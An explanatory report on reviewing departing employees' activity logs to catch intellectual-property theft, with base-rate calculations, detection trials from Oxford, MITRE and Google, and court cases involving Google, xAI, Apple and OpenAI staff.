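An employer can avoid the risks of the notice period by cutting off access as soon as someone resigns. Moore and colleagues describe this as a separate procedure, in which the company also escorts the person off the premises. The company loses the remaining weeks of work, a proper handover and some goodwill. They suggest a severance payment could help restore the goodwill. An employee on garden leave also has no access or work after giving notice, but stays on the payroll and may not yet join a rival.

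If an employer cuts off access at notice, the lookback is the only way to find earlier copying. Doing so may also encourage early copying, because employees who have seen colleagues lose access on the day they resigned know to take files before giving notice. An employer could instead remove access to the most valuable systems at notice and to the rest on the last day. An AI lab, for example, could close checkpoint storage to a departing researcher but keep shared documents open for the handover.

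Disabling a leaver's main account on the last day may not end their access. They may know shared passwords, and programs often use digital keys that work without anyone logging in. Someone has to change the passwords and cancel the keys, including any the leaver created for training jobs or coding agents. Documents the leaver shared with a private address also stay accessible from that address until someone changes the sharing settings. Hanley and colleagues found several cases in which insiders got back in through accounts their former employer had not closed.

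The company also needs a list of the equipment it issued to check what comes back. A laptop that a former employee keeps may still contain files or have open connections to company systems. If the IT department erases a returned laptop for the next user, it may destroy the only record of what the employee copied to a memory stick. Copying the disk first preserves that evidence.

A departing employee who gets a device back after the company examines it can still use it to take files. In one case in CERT's collection, a chemical company examined the laptop of a senior research scientist who had announced his resignation, then gave it back to him. Early the next morning, he came in and copied more than 500 documents from it to an external drive.

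## How much theft a leaver review can catch

Nobody seems to have published a test of CERT's leaver review at a working company. When Moore and colleagues set out the procedure in 2012, they had prototypes running in a laboratory but knew of no organisation that used it in practice. They were somewhat reassured that American security standards require federal agencies to review their logs and control what crosses their network boundary. A year later, Moore and colleagues still knew of no organisation using the procedure. They called testing it inside organisations necessary but difficult, because insider attacks are rare and closer scrutiny could lead to false accusations.

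No such test appears to have followed. *Insight into Insiders and IT* (2018), a survey of research on insider threats, lists Hanley and Montelibano's email rule as a demonstration. It also describes PRODIGAL, a project that tried several detection methods on records from about 5,500 real users after CERT had added staged attacks. The project tested monitoring of all users rather than of leavers specifically.

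Theft is rare, so a proper test of a leaver review would be slow. Researchers would need about 95 known thieves to estimate the share that a review catches to within ten percentage points either way. A company with six thieves a year would take 16 years to reach that number. The researchers would also need another way to find the thieves whom the review missed, because nobody knows who they are.

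### Trials at three multinationals

The closest thing to a field test is a University of Oxford study, *Insider-threat detection* (2022). Erola, Agrafiotis and colleagues tested their monitoring software at three multinational companies for about six months each. The software covered all staff. It learned each person's normal behaviour over one or two months, then raised an alert when their activity changed.

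| Company | Users | Alerts per day | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (IT services) | 4,330 | About 360 | No alert linked to insider activity |
| B (energy) | 19,786 | 3,713, or 378 from alerts designed for the staged cases | Found one of eight staged insiders |
| C (energy) | 33,542 | 2,350 | Privacy concerns kept analysts from commenting on the alerts |

The software caught one of the eight staged thefts, the only one it had a fair chance of detecting. In the other seven cases, either the company had not supplied the relevant data or the theft was staged during the training period, when the software was still learning what was normal. The one success shows that detection is possible, but a single case is too few to give a useful estimate of how often it works.

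The alert counts are more informative, although the researchers inflated them by trying out many types of alert. At company A's rate, 60 days of an average employee's records would contain about five alerts. A leaver review that treated any alert as suspicious would therefore flag a large share of honest leavers.

### When the procedure's assumptions fail

One of the three assumptions behind Moore and colleagues' procedure is that most of the harm from a theft comes after the thief has left, so finding the theft any time before the last day is soon enough. This is reasonable for an engineer who copies designs to use in a new job, but wrong for the research engineer in CERT's files who sold his employer's secrets for more than five years, and for the fictional Steve, who had given his friend much of the code before his exit interview. Moore and colleagues accept that in such cases a review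 can do little to prevent the harm, though it may still help the company recover its material.

They also assume that employers log everyone's activity continuously but cannot examine everyone's logs closely. The Oxford trials cast doubt on the assumption about logging. Erola and colleagues found that most logged events identified a network address instead of a person. Company C could not match addresses to people because an outside contractor held the necessary records and restricted access to them. A security vendor asked one of the companies to pay for access to the company's own data. When logs are missing or have no names attached, a reviewer may find nothing and wrongly clear a thief.

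The remaining assumption is that the employer knows about a departure in advance. If someone resigns and leaves within the hour, reviewers can still search stored logs, but they cannot watch the person's final weeks, block a transfer or raise the evidence at an exit interview. Moore and colleagues suspected that their procedure would also work less well for people who are dismissed or forced to resign, and they planned to study the difference. Employees who steal but never leave do not get a leaver review.

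### An illustrative calculation

Even when all three assumptions hold, the number of thieves a review catches depends on how many leavers steal, when they do it and how well reviewers recognise it. Take an invented company with 2,000 staff and make these assumptions:

- 300 people leave in a year, and six of them steal IP before they go.
- 70% of last thefts fall in the final 60 days of employment.
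- Reviewers recognise 80% of the last thefts in those 60 days.
- Reviewers wrongly flag 5% of honest leavers.

The 70% comes from CERT's 26 court cases of theft, and the other figures are guesses. Six thieves among 300 leavers is 2%, which happens to match the share of leavers who broke data policies in Netskope's study, but not everyone who broke a policy was a thief.

The review would catch 6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 3.36 thieves and flag 294 × 0.05 = 14.7 honest people, so about three of the roughly 18 flagged leavers would be thieves. It would miss about two thieves because they made their last copy before the 60 days began, and about one because reviewers looked at the theft without recognising it.

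A flag raises the chance that a leaver is a thief from 2% to about 19%, so roughly four out of five flagged people are innocent. A clean review lowers the chance from 2% to about 0.9%, which is some reassurance but doesn't prove honesty.

The results change a great deal with the assumptions. Each row below changes one of them and leaves the others alone:

| Assumption changed | Thieves caught | False flags | Chance that a flagged leaver is a thief |
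|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 | 14.7 | 19% |
| 40% of last thefts fall in the final 60 days | 1.9 | 14.7 | 12% |
| Reviewers recognise 40% of those thefts | 1.7 | 14.7 | 10% |
| Reviewers wrongly flag 1% of honest leavers | 3.4 | 2.9 | 53% |
| Reviewers wrongly flag 20% of honest leavers | 3.4 | 58.8 | 5% |
| One leaver steals | 0.6 | 15.0 | 4% |
| 15 leavers steal | 8.4 | 14.3 | 37% |

An employer can't do much about the base rate of theft, but it can reduce false flags by making sure reviewers know what each leaver's job involved. Even if the review catches no more thieves, cutting the false-flag rate from 5% to 1% nearly triples the chance that a flag is right.

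The number of thieves caught also varies by chance, because there are so few of them. If each has a 56% chance of being caught (0.7 × 0.8), the company will catch two or fewer of its six in about a quarter of years. A drop from four caught last year to two this year is therefore almost no evidence that the review is getting worse.

### Reviewing everyone instead

If the same company reviewed all 2,000 employees every 60 days, it would carry out about 12,000 reviews a year, 11,700 more than if it reviewed only leavers. With the same error rates, it would catch 4.8 of the six thieves, one or two more than a leaver review would, because no theft would fall outside the period under review. It would also wrongly flag about 600 people.

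If each review took two hours, reviewing all leavers would take 600 hours a year, about a third of one person's working time. Reviewing all staff would take 24,000 hours, or about 13 full-time staff. About one leaver review in 70 would cover a last theft, compared with one in 2,000 if all staff were reviewed.

The comparison so far understates the value of reviewing everyone, because it leaves out thieves who never resign. If another six people steal and stay, the leaver review still catches 3.4 thieves, or 28% of the new total. If another 24 steal and stay, it catches 11%. Reviewing everyone would catch 80% in both cases.

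Nobody knows how many such thieves a typical company has. With these error rates, a flag from the all-staff review would be as reliable as one from the leaver review only if the company had about 170 thieves a year, or one for every 12 employees. The leaver review therefore finds much more theft per hour of work, but it may catch only a small part of the total.

Focusing on leavers has other advantages. Moore and colleagues point out that what a company does before and when an employee leaves is vital to preserving its legal options. If reviewers find copying before the last day, the company can save the logs, examine the laptop and perhaps recover the files before a competitor sees them. A signed offer from a rival may also help a court decide why someone copied a design, since an employee with no plans to leave could easily have made the same copy for their job.

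Patrick Reidy, formerly the FBI's chief information security officer, also said in Nextgov's *Insider Threats ≠ Hackers* (2013) that the personnel department's information about who was facing discipline or dismissal was much more valuable than software that tracks people's digital habits. This supports choosing whom to watch by their circumstances, although the FBI was mainly worried about spies.

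### Can reviewers recognise a theft?

The weakest assumption in the calculation is that reviewers recognise 80% of thefts. CERT's cases cannot be used to improve this estimate, because they include no honest employees for comparison. MITRE, a US not-for-profit research organisation, has run experiments that include this comparison.

MITRE's *Malicious Insiders’ Information Search and Collection Indicators from UAM* explains that security tools designed to detect rule-breaking may miss malicious insiders who use their legitimate access. MITRE therefore wanted to find out whether thieves search for and collect information differently from colleagues who need it for work.

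In 2018, 150 employees working on site searched a live corporate network for sensitive information and collected it, but did not take it out. In 2021, another 150, all working remotely because of the pandemic, did the same task and then sent the information off the network. MITRE's *Cyber Indicators of Malicious Insider Threat* (2024) describes how the researchers divided the 2021 participants:

| Group | Task | Expertise |
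|---|---|---|
| Benign | Find internal information and send it out as part of a job for a government customer | Ordinary |
| Malicious | Find the same kind of information and send it to a competitor | Ordinary |
| "Super malicious" | The same as the malicious group | Deep knowledge of cyber attack and defence |

Sensors recorded more than ten terabytes of data on participants' computer activity during the week of the task and the weeks before and after it. The researchers also interviewed participants about their decisions. The groups did nearly the same thing for different reasons, so the experiment tested the problem a leaver review faces. A data owner who sees that an engineer sent out a design has to work out whether it went to a customer or a competitor, and whether the engineer had a good reason.

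MITRE's *Data-Driven Cyber Indicators of Malicious Insider Threat* (2024) found that many exfiltration methods left traces in the logs, but that malicious use was difficult to tell from normal work. It concluded that detecting exfiltration was unlikely to be worth the effort unless employers combined it with other evidence.

Participants' behaviour beforehand was more revealing. Malicious employees searched for and collected information differently from benign employees doing the same task, and most of these differences held for both office and remote workers. But most of the useful signs appeared only in records from the employee's own computer, so a reviewer with only mail and network logs would miss them. Working at odd hours was a weak sign unless it was extreme, although some of the thieves in CERT's files did come in at unusual times.

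Knowing the order of events did little to help identify malicious participants. MITRE's researchers generated nearly six million sequences from 8,000 activities they had already identified as possible warning signs, but only 13 sequences looked potentially useful. With so many candidates and at most a few hundred participants, some of the 13 could have fitted by chance, so they would need testing on other people. The researchers recommend looking for risky activities that occur around the same time, in any order, but say more work is needed to establish how close together they should be.

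If searching and collecting are the best signs, reviewers need a lookback long enough to include logs from when the employee was doing them, which may be well before the files left the company. MITRE's experiment can't show how long before, because its participants had a week and a real thief can take months.

The participants were also following instructions, did not risk their jobs and were not about to leave. MITRE's summaries don't give the share of malicious participants an analyst would have caught. The experiments are a good reason to doubt the assumed 80%, but don't provide a figure to replace it.

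Dark Reading's *5 Lessons From The FBI Insider Threat Program* (2013) reports that Reidy told a conference the FBI had built a system to predict which insiders would turn malicious, and that it did worse than random guessing. The bureau then switched to comparing people's behaviour with a baseline, which Reidy called far more effective. MITRE's researchers, however, found anomaly detection unhelpful. Reidy gave no success rate, so it is hard to know how much weight to give the disagreement.

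Reidy also recommended collecting at least six months of baseline data before trying to detect anything. For a 60-day search, that means keeping about eight months of logs, while CERT's procedure requires only 30 days. With 30 days of logs, a reviewer could see that someone had downloaded 400 files but not whether they did so every month.

### What happens when thieves know about the window

A thief who knows that the company examines only the last 60 days can steal earlier. Moore and colleagues warned that their procedure would become "largely ineffective" if enough people did so. They thought the risk was tolerable because most thieves in CERT's cases had been opportunistic and unsophisticated. They also expected the review to deter at least as many people as it pushed into greater secrecy, but they had no data on either group.

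At the invented company, 2.6 of the six thieves get away with it when nobody knows about the review. If the company announces the review, and this deters one thief who would have stolen in the final 60 days but leads another to steal earlier, the number rises to 3.2. It rises because the review would probably have caught both thieves if it had not been announced, and now one of them escapes. Both numbers are still well below the six who would succeed without a review, so Moore and colleagues could be right that the procedure is worthwhile overall.

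Game theorists have studied how to inspect people who adapt to inspection. *Audit Games* (2013) models a defender who can check only one of several targets and an attacker who knows the defender's policy. The defender chooses a probability of checking each target, so the attacker can't be sure that any of them will go unchecked. *Get Your Workload in Order* (2018) applies a similar idea to an auditor with a fixed budget, who randomizes the order in which they examine types of alert.

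An employer could similarly examine the last 60 days for every leaver and a full year for a random fifth of them. Someone who stole before the final 60 days would then face a 16% chance of being caught (0.2 × 0.8) instead of none. They would still be much less likely to be caught than someone who stole in the final 60 days, who would face an 80% chance. The longer searches would also wrongly flag more innocent activity.

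### False accusation

If the invented company confronted all 18 flagged leavers, it would accuse about 15 innocent people a year. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* explains why false alarms usually outnumber real ones when the danger is rare. We put up with this for fire alarms because a false one is a small inconvenience. A false accusation of theft is much worse, particularly for someone about to start a new job. In CERT's fictional case, the company also wrote to Steve's intended business partner. If Steve had been innocent, he could have lost the job because of that letter.

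The Oxford trials show that innocent employees can look guilty. One employee of company A had decrypted so many files that the security analysts were worried that they had missed it. They investigated and found that the employee had been copying non-sensitive files between hard drives for legitimate purposes. Another employee set off email, file and device alerts within two days, which looked like exfiltration. The analysts judged these alerts to be false alarms and linked them to an unusual work schedule, although they couldn't fully explain the behaviour.

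Erola and colleagues had signed agreements with all three companies stating that the software's results were not evidence of malicious behaviour and that nobody could use them to incriminate an employee. Employers could sensibly apply the same rule to leaver reviews and treat a flag as a reason to ask questions.

Asking the data owner before confronting anyone would help a lot. Suppose data owners can explain 80% of the false flags but mistakenly clear 10% of the thieves. The company would be left with about three thieves and three innocent people. An accusation would still be wrong about half the time, so the employee should have a chance to explain before the company acts.

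Departing employees are at a particular disadvantage here. A reviewer who knows someone is joining a competitor may interpret an ordinary download less charitably. If the company has closed the employee's account, the employee can't look up the message in which a manager asked for the file. Someone who copied documents to report wrongdoing may also look like a thief in the logs. HSToday's *Four Reasons Why It Will Be Harder to Catch the Next Insider* warns that judging whether an employee is trustworthy is harder than it seems, and that mistakes in either direction can have lasting consequences.

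Reviewing every leaver by the same criteria is fairer than picking people out, but it doesn't make a flag any more accurate.

### Limiting access

Limits on access can prevent theft no matter when it would have happened, without anyone having to guess an employee's intentions. They work best against people who want material they don't have permission to use, like the lead insiders in 11 of CERT's 21 Ambitious Leader cases.

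But most thieves don't need extra access. In CERT's 2011 study, 38 of the 48 insiders stole from their own area of work. An employer can't keep engineers away from the designs they work on, though it can make those designs harder to copy in bulk or move to a private device.

A more drastic option is to cut off all access when an employee gives notice. Moore and colleagues suggest it for employers who consider the risk of the notice period unacceptable even with a review. If everyone at the invented company worked a month's notice, CERT's 2013 curve would put 46% of last thefts in that month, so cutting off access would block the last thefts of about three of the six thieves, with no false flags. It would not recover earlier copies, and it might encourage employees to copy more before they give notice.

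Cutting off access for all 300 leavers would also lose the company a month's work from each, or 25 years of working time in total, while the review takes about a third of one person's year. That much lost work is hard to justify, but closing only the most valuable systems to leavers would lose much less.

### Watching the most sensitive data all year

Google has shown that a large company can monitor every employee if software decides whose records a person should examine. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Google has used since 2018. When an employee opens a document, database table or internal website, the system compares the employee's role and regular coworkers with the people who usually open it. An engineer who opens a file that nobody in similar work normally uses gets a high score.

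The system has to flag very few harmless events. If a company logs 10 million events a day and the software wrongly flags 0.1% of them, analysts receive 10,000 false alerts a day. Google's researchers therefore combined each person's activity over seven days and ranked people instead of single events.

The researchers tested the system on 15 volunteers, who spent two weeks looking for sensitive information outside their normal work. The possible targets included unpublished AI research, source code and model weights. In a company of more than 100,000 employees, with analysts able to examine ten people a day, the system selected three or four of the 15 volunteers for review. The researchers assumed that an analyst would recognise an attacker after examining their records, so the number caught in practice could be lower.

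Ten examinations a day is a small workload. If 15% of 100,000 employees left each year, reviewing every leaver would mean about 41 reviews a day. These figures weaken CERT's assumption that close attention to all staff is impractical, at least for a company with Google's engineers and data.

However, Kantchelian and colleagues state that the system can't detect theft of sensitive files that are relevant to the thief's own work, and Google relies on other defences for that. Most of the thieves in CERT's 2011 study took that kind of material, so the result with volunteers, who deliberately looked outside their own work, probably overstates how many real IP thieves the system would find. The system also doesn't cover AI agents, because it assesses people based on their coworkers.

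A smaller company could instead have people regularly review everyone who can open its most valuable files. Suppose that 200 of the 2,000 employees have such access and that the invented company has 12 thieves a year, six who leave and six who stay. Half of each group take the most valuable files. If every thief steals within a single 60-day period and the error rates are the same as before, the options compare as follows:

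| Approach | Reviews per year | Thieves caught, out of 12 | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leavers only, final 60 days | 300 | 3.4 | 15 |
| The 200 people with sensitive access, every 60 days | 1,200 | 4.8 | 60 |
| Both of these | 1,500 | 6.5 | 75 |
| All staff, every 60 days | 12,000 | 9.6 | 600 |

The number of thieves caught understates the value of the review of sensitive access, because all 4.8 thieves it catches were taking the files whose loss would hurt most. It also catches people who steal early or who steal and never leave, and thieves can't avoid it by waiting for a safe period. But it needs four times as many reviews as the leaver review and produces four times as many false flags.

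A company that already reviews sensitive access all year would catch another 1.7 thieves by adding a leaver review. This would take 300 extra reviews, or 180 for each thief caught, compared with 250 in the year-round review. All of these extra thieves would have taken less valuable material, however, so a company with time for only one kind of review would have to decide how much more it would cost to lose its best files.

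## When material was taken in recent AI and technology cases

Court papers often record the day someone copied files, the day they resigned and the day their employer found out, so we can check whether a leaver review would have covered the copying. Most of these papers give only one side's account, either what an employer alleges in a complaint or what prosecutors hope to prove in an indictment. The main facts rest on a jury's verdict in only one of the cases below, that of Linwei Ding at Google.

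Most of the cases concern trade secrets. Under US federal law, a trade secret is information that has value because others don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. An employer who sues therefore has to show that the files an employee copied contained such information, as well as that the employee copied them.

### Months before notice: Linwei Ding at Google

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. According to the Justice Department's *Indictment* (2024), he uploaded confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account at intervals between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. He pasted material from Google's files into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those. In the Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested*, prosecutors alleged that this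 method let him evade Google's data loss prevention system.

The first indictment mentioned more than 500 files. The second mentioned more than 1,000, according to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*. The files described the chips, network cards and software that Google uses to train and run large AI models. The trade secrets that prosecutors listed did not include model weights.

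Ding gave notice on 26 December 2023 and named 5 January 2024 as his last day. The main dates in the Justice Department's documents are:

| Date | Event | Days before his planned last day |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2022 | First upload | 594 |
| 13 June 2022 | Emails from a Chinese start-up about a post as chief technology officer | 571 |
| 2 May 2023 | Last upload of the main series | 248 |
| 2 December 2023 | Uploads more files, to a second personal account | 34 |
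| 8 December 2023 | Signs a statement that he has deleted all his copies | 28 |
| 13 to 26 December 2023 | At some point, downloads the stolen files to his own computer | 10 to 23 |
| 26 December 2023 | Gives notice | 10 |
| About 29 December 2023 | Google discovers the main series of uploads | 7 |

When Ding resigned, the last upload of the main series was 238 days old, so a search of the previous 30, 60 or even 90 days would have missed the whole series. He made the 2 December upload 24 days before he gave notice and 34 days before his planned last day. A 30-day search counting back from notice would have found it, but one counting back from the last day, as Moore and colleagues recommend, would have missed it by four days.

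Google's monitoring had already detected the December upload. Ding told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his work and had no intention of leaving, and he signed the statement about deleting his copies. He later downloaded the files to his own computer, less than two weeks before he resigned, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage And Theft*. He probably downloaded them from his personal account, in which case Google's corporate logs would not have recorded the download.

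Around 29 December, Google learned that Ding had presented himself as the chief executive of his own start-up at an investor conference in Beijing a month earlier. It locked his laptop remotely, searched the history of his network activity and found older uploads going back 19 months. If Google had searched a full year of that history when it questioned him on 8 December, it would have found some of the earlier uploads 18 days before he resigned. Finding one suspicious transfer is a good reason to search much further back than usual.

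The timing of Ding's copying matched his business plans more closely than his departure. His first upload came about three weeks before the emails about the job. Prosecutors told the jury that he uploaded more documents when potential investors asked for technical details, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). Because of the December upload, he would still count towards CERT's figure for insiders who stole within a month of resigning, as well as among those who began more than a month before they left.

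Google's Facade system was already running, but it can't detect theft of files related to the thief's own work. Ding's job gave him permission to read about the data centres.

His lawyers argued that he never used, sold or passed on the documents, and that they weren't trade secrets because Google had not protected them properly. They said that more than 160,000 employees could open many of the 105 documents at issue, and that some had no confidentiality notice. The jury was not persuaded, but poor labelling would make reviews of departing employees harder.

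On 29 January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence about the Chinese government but let the theft convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge as finding no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government.

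Ding was sentenced on 1 September to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. He is appealing, and the US State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

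### Three days before notice: Xuechen Li at xAI

Li was one of roughly the first 20 engineers at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and helped train its Grok model. His work gave him access to components across all of the company's technology. According to xAI's *Complaint* (2025), he copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage on Friday 25 July 2025, resigned on Monday 28 July and left on Friday 1 August. He had already accepted a job at OpenAI, due to start on 19 August.

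xAI points out that Li received the last of about $7 million from selling company shares on the day of the alleged copying. A share sale would be a poor trigger for a review, though. xAI had arranged the sales itself, the second one partly because it wanted to keep him.

Every version of the leaver review described earlier would have covered 25 July, three days before Li gave notice and seven days before his last day. xAI alleges that he renamed and compressed the files before uploading them, and that he deleted his browser history and system logs. Its security software still kept a record of the transfer. On his last day, Li signed a certificate that he had returned all company material, and xAI says it relied on this and let him leave without investigating further. Staff found the record ten days later, on 11 August, in a routine review of logs. A search during his notice period could have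 found the transfer before he left, but reviewers would have had only four days.

xAI's discovery came late, but still eight days before Li was due to start at OpenAI. It sent him a letter on 11 August demanding the files back. xAI alleges that on the same day he changed the password to the account holding them, and that his lawyer later told the company he couldn't remember the new one. An employer can preserve its own logs and laptops before confronting someone, but it doesn't control a former employee's private account.

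xAI also alleges that Li admitted taking the files, both in a handwritten statement and at two meetings in August with his lawyer present. Li has denied wrongdoing. The law firm Beck Reed Riden reports that the court granted a temporary restraining order against him, after finding that xAI was likely to succeed on its trade secret claim. Such an order is an emergency measure, and the finding is not a final judgment.

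### xAI's failed suit against OpenAI

In September 2025 xAI also sued OpenAI, claiming that OpenAI had hired xAI's staff to get xAI's secrets. xAI pointed to eight former employees, including Li and another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture.

xAI's claims about the eight varied widely. In its *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025), OpenAI summarised xAI's allegation that Fraiture had downloaded source code and other confidential material, then deleted the code from his personal device while on garden leave. If so, the copy was gone before he started at OpenAI, and garden leave could not have prevented the download because he made it while he still had access. OpenAI argued that xAI accused five others only of having had access to its secrets and then changing jobs.

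OpenAI said Li had never worked for the company. xAI alleged that a recruiter had sent him a link to a cloud storage location the day before he uploaded source code to his own account. OpenAI replied that the link led to paperwork about pay and benefits, and that xAI did not claim Li had sent the code there. New employers often send paperwork in the same week that someone accepts a job, so the link could have an innocent explanation even though the timing looks suspicious.

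Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's trade secrets suit against OpenAI on 24 February 2026 but allowed xAI to amend it. She wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). xAI had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI induced anyone to steal, or that the former employees used stolen secrets after joining OpenAI. The Daily Journal quotes her as saying that xAI might have claims against "a couple of its former employees", who were not defendants.

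The amended complaint focused on a presentation that xAI said Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. OpenAI had earlier denied that any such presentation took place. Lin dismissed the suit again on 15 June, this time without permission to amend (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*, 2026). She reasoned that companies routinely ask candidates about their past work, so she could not infer from such questions that OpenAI had pushed Li to leak secrets. Otherwise, she wrote, employers might face liability "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work" (quoted in Reuters, *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

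The two rulings ended in the new employer's favour, but they did not decide whether Li or Fraiture took anything.

### Between notice and the last day: Di Liu at Apple

Apple (2025) makes a similar claim about Di Liu, an engineer who left for Snap, a maker of augmented reality glasses. Apple alleges that he received Snap's offer on 18 October 2024, waited until 30 October to give notice, and told colleagues he wanted to spend more time with his family and look after his health. Apple therefore let him work for two more weeks and keep his access.

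Apple alleges that during those two weeks he copied more than a dozen folders containing thousands of files to his personal cloud storage, according to California Insider's *Apple Sues Former Employee for Allegedly Stealing Proprietary Information*. The allegation fits the procedure of Moore and colleagues well because the alleged copying was done in bulk, after notice, and to an outside account. A review of his work laptop showed that he had been negotiating with Snap.

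If Apple's account is right, it left his access open because it relied on a false explanation. An employer that cuts off access only for employees who say they are joining a competitor gives them a reason to lie. A review of every departing employee doesn't depend on what they say about their plans.

### The last day: OpenAI's claim about an employee returning to Apple

In July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI over several other former employees. In October OpenAI told the court about an employee who had joined it from Apple and returned to Apple after six months. It alleged that he had sent more than 100 confidential files about an unreleased device to personal accounts. The files included images of the device, manufacturing data and supplier information, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Employee Sent Over 100 Confidential Files* (2026).

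OpenAI says he sent some of the files just after midnight in Singapore on 2 June 2026, his last day. At OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco it was just after 9 a.m. on 1 June. A reviewer who searched the logs a day or two before he left would have missed this transfer. To catch a transfer this late, a reviewer has to keep checking the logs until the account closes or search them again afterwards.

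OpenAI says it learned of the transfers through a forensic investigation that arose from Apple's suit. Apple sued 38 days after the man left, so by OpenAI's account he had the files for at least five weeks before anyone there noticed. A final search of the logs on 3 June might have found the transfers, if the logs recorded email or uploads to personal accounts.

OpenAI also alleges that he gave a presentation about its product plans to senior Apple executives. Apple says OpenAI first raised the matter on 9 October. Apple replied on 12 October that it had been unable to find any OpenAI confidential information and asked for details to help it search. Apple also says it has procedures to stop new staff from using past employers' confidential information (Reuters, *OpenAI employee who left for Apple took files about unreleased device*, 2026). At the time of these filings, the court had made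 no findings on either side's statements.

### After departure: Chang Liu at Apple

Apple's suit centers on Chang Liu (Apple alleges no relation to Di Liu), an electrical engineer who left Apple for OpenAI in January 2026 after eight years. Apple's *Complaint for Trade Secret Misappropriation and Breach of Contract* (2026) says he did not answer when the company tried to arrange an exit interview and confirm that he had returned his devices. Apple alleges that he kept a work laptop and messaged a former colleague, "I still have another computer".

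Some weeks after leaving, he allegedly discovered that he could still open Apple's network storage, according to PPC Land. A previously unknown fault in the login system had left his access working. Apple alleges that he downloaded dozens of confidential files over several weeks while developing hardware for OpenAI. It also accuses him of using a former colleague's work computer without permission.

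Liu made these downloads after his last day, so a search of his activity up to then would not have found them. Gardner and colleagues recommend continuing the review for 30 days after departure, which might have caught the first of them, but for someone who left in January that period would end by 2 March at the latest. Liu's silence about his devices was a warning sign, and getting the laptop back and disconnecting it from the network would have been more useful than a longer search.

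Apple discovered the bug while investigating messages between Liu and Yu-Ting "Alyssa" Peng, who still worked at Apple, according to Ars Technica's *Apple sues OpenAI after ex-engineer allegedly used bug to steal trade secrets* (2026). Apple alleges that Liu was recruiting her for OpenAI and coached her on copying files in a way that would "avoid trouble with the security team".

Apple made more allegations when it obtained a MacBook that Liu had used after leaving. Apple claims the laptop showed that he opened a power converter circuit diagram in March 2026 and trained an AI agent on Apple's information, according to Reuters' *Apple Alleges OpenAI Employee Accessed Circuit Plans After Joining Startup* (2026). In its filing, quoted in Daring Fireball's *Apple Reveals Forensic Evidence From Chang Liu’s MacBook in OpenAI Lawsuit* (2026), Apple also alleges that he used the diagram in his work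 at OpenAI and sent a colleague there instructions for destroying evidence. Liu has filed a declaration responding to the claims about evidence and his use of Apple's files.

#### Leavers who know the procedure

Apple's complaint also alleges that Tang Tan, a former vice president who is now OpenAI's chief hardware officer, met OpenAI or its collaborators in the months before he left Apple, and that he began emailing himself information about Apple's suppliers during that period. A review limited to his last 30 days at Apple could have missed the earliest of those emails. Apple says other employees emailed confidential information to personal accounts shortly before leaving for OpenAI.

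Apple's allegations about its leaving procedures are directly relevant to whether reviews of departing employees work. *Apple sues OpenAI over alleged trade secret theft* (Tilo, 2026) describes Apple's claim that Tan told recruits not to reveal their next employer, so that they could keep their access for longer. Apple also claims that, before recruits gave notice, he and his colleagues gave them an internal Apple document about security checks on leavers, marked "Need to Know".

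If Apple's claim is true, employees who steal don't have to work out the timing themselves. A competitor that hires many people from one company can tell each new recruit what it knows about that company's checks.

OpenAI denies Apple's allegations and has asked the court to dismiss the suit. Its spokesperson said it had "no interest in other companies' trade secrets". In October, Judge Edward Davila allowed Apple to collect data from some former employees' devices and question three of them early. After a hearing on 14 October, he had not yet ruled on the motion to dismiss or set a trial date, but he had asked the parties to plan for a trial in July 2027.

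### No departure: the recorder at OpenAI

In another recent case, which did not involve a resignation, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder in an executive conference room on 30 September 2026. It was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. According to the Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), the company determined that someone had installed it about two days earlier. On 9 October, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, who had worked at OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with intercepting or trying to intercept private conversations.

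Security cameras had recorded the accused OpenAI employee near the room on several dates, although he was not authorized to attend meetings there. OpenAI fired him. The company said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data, according to *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026). The charge is an allegation, and prosecutors have not explained what he might have wanted to do with the recordings.

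His employer would not have started a leaver review, because he had not resigned, and a search of file logs would not have found a device that recorded speech. At an AI lab, a conversation about which research is working could be as useful to a competitor as a document, and it involves no download that the lab could detect.

### The cases together

| Person and employer | When the taking happened | How it came to light | Would a leaver review have covered it? | Legal position |
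|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, Google | Main series ended 238 days before notice; another upload 24 days before notice | Monitoring caught the late upload; news of his start-up led to the rest | The late upload only, if counting back 30 days from notice | Convicted of theft; appealing |
| Tang Tan, Apple | Alleged: began in the months before departure | Apple's investigation | Perhaps not the earliest emails | Denied; suit pending in October 2026 |
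| Xuechen Li, xAI | Alleged: three days before notice | Routine log review ten days after departure | Yes | Denied; temporary order against him |
| Di Liu, Apple | Alleged: in the two weeks after notice | Review of his work laptop | Yes | Apple sued in 2025 |
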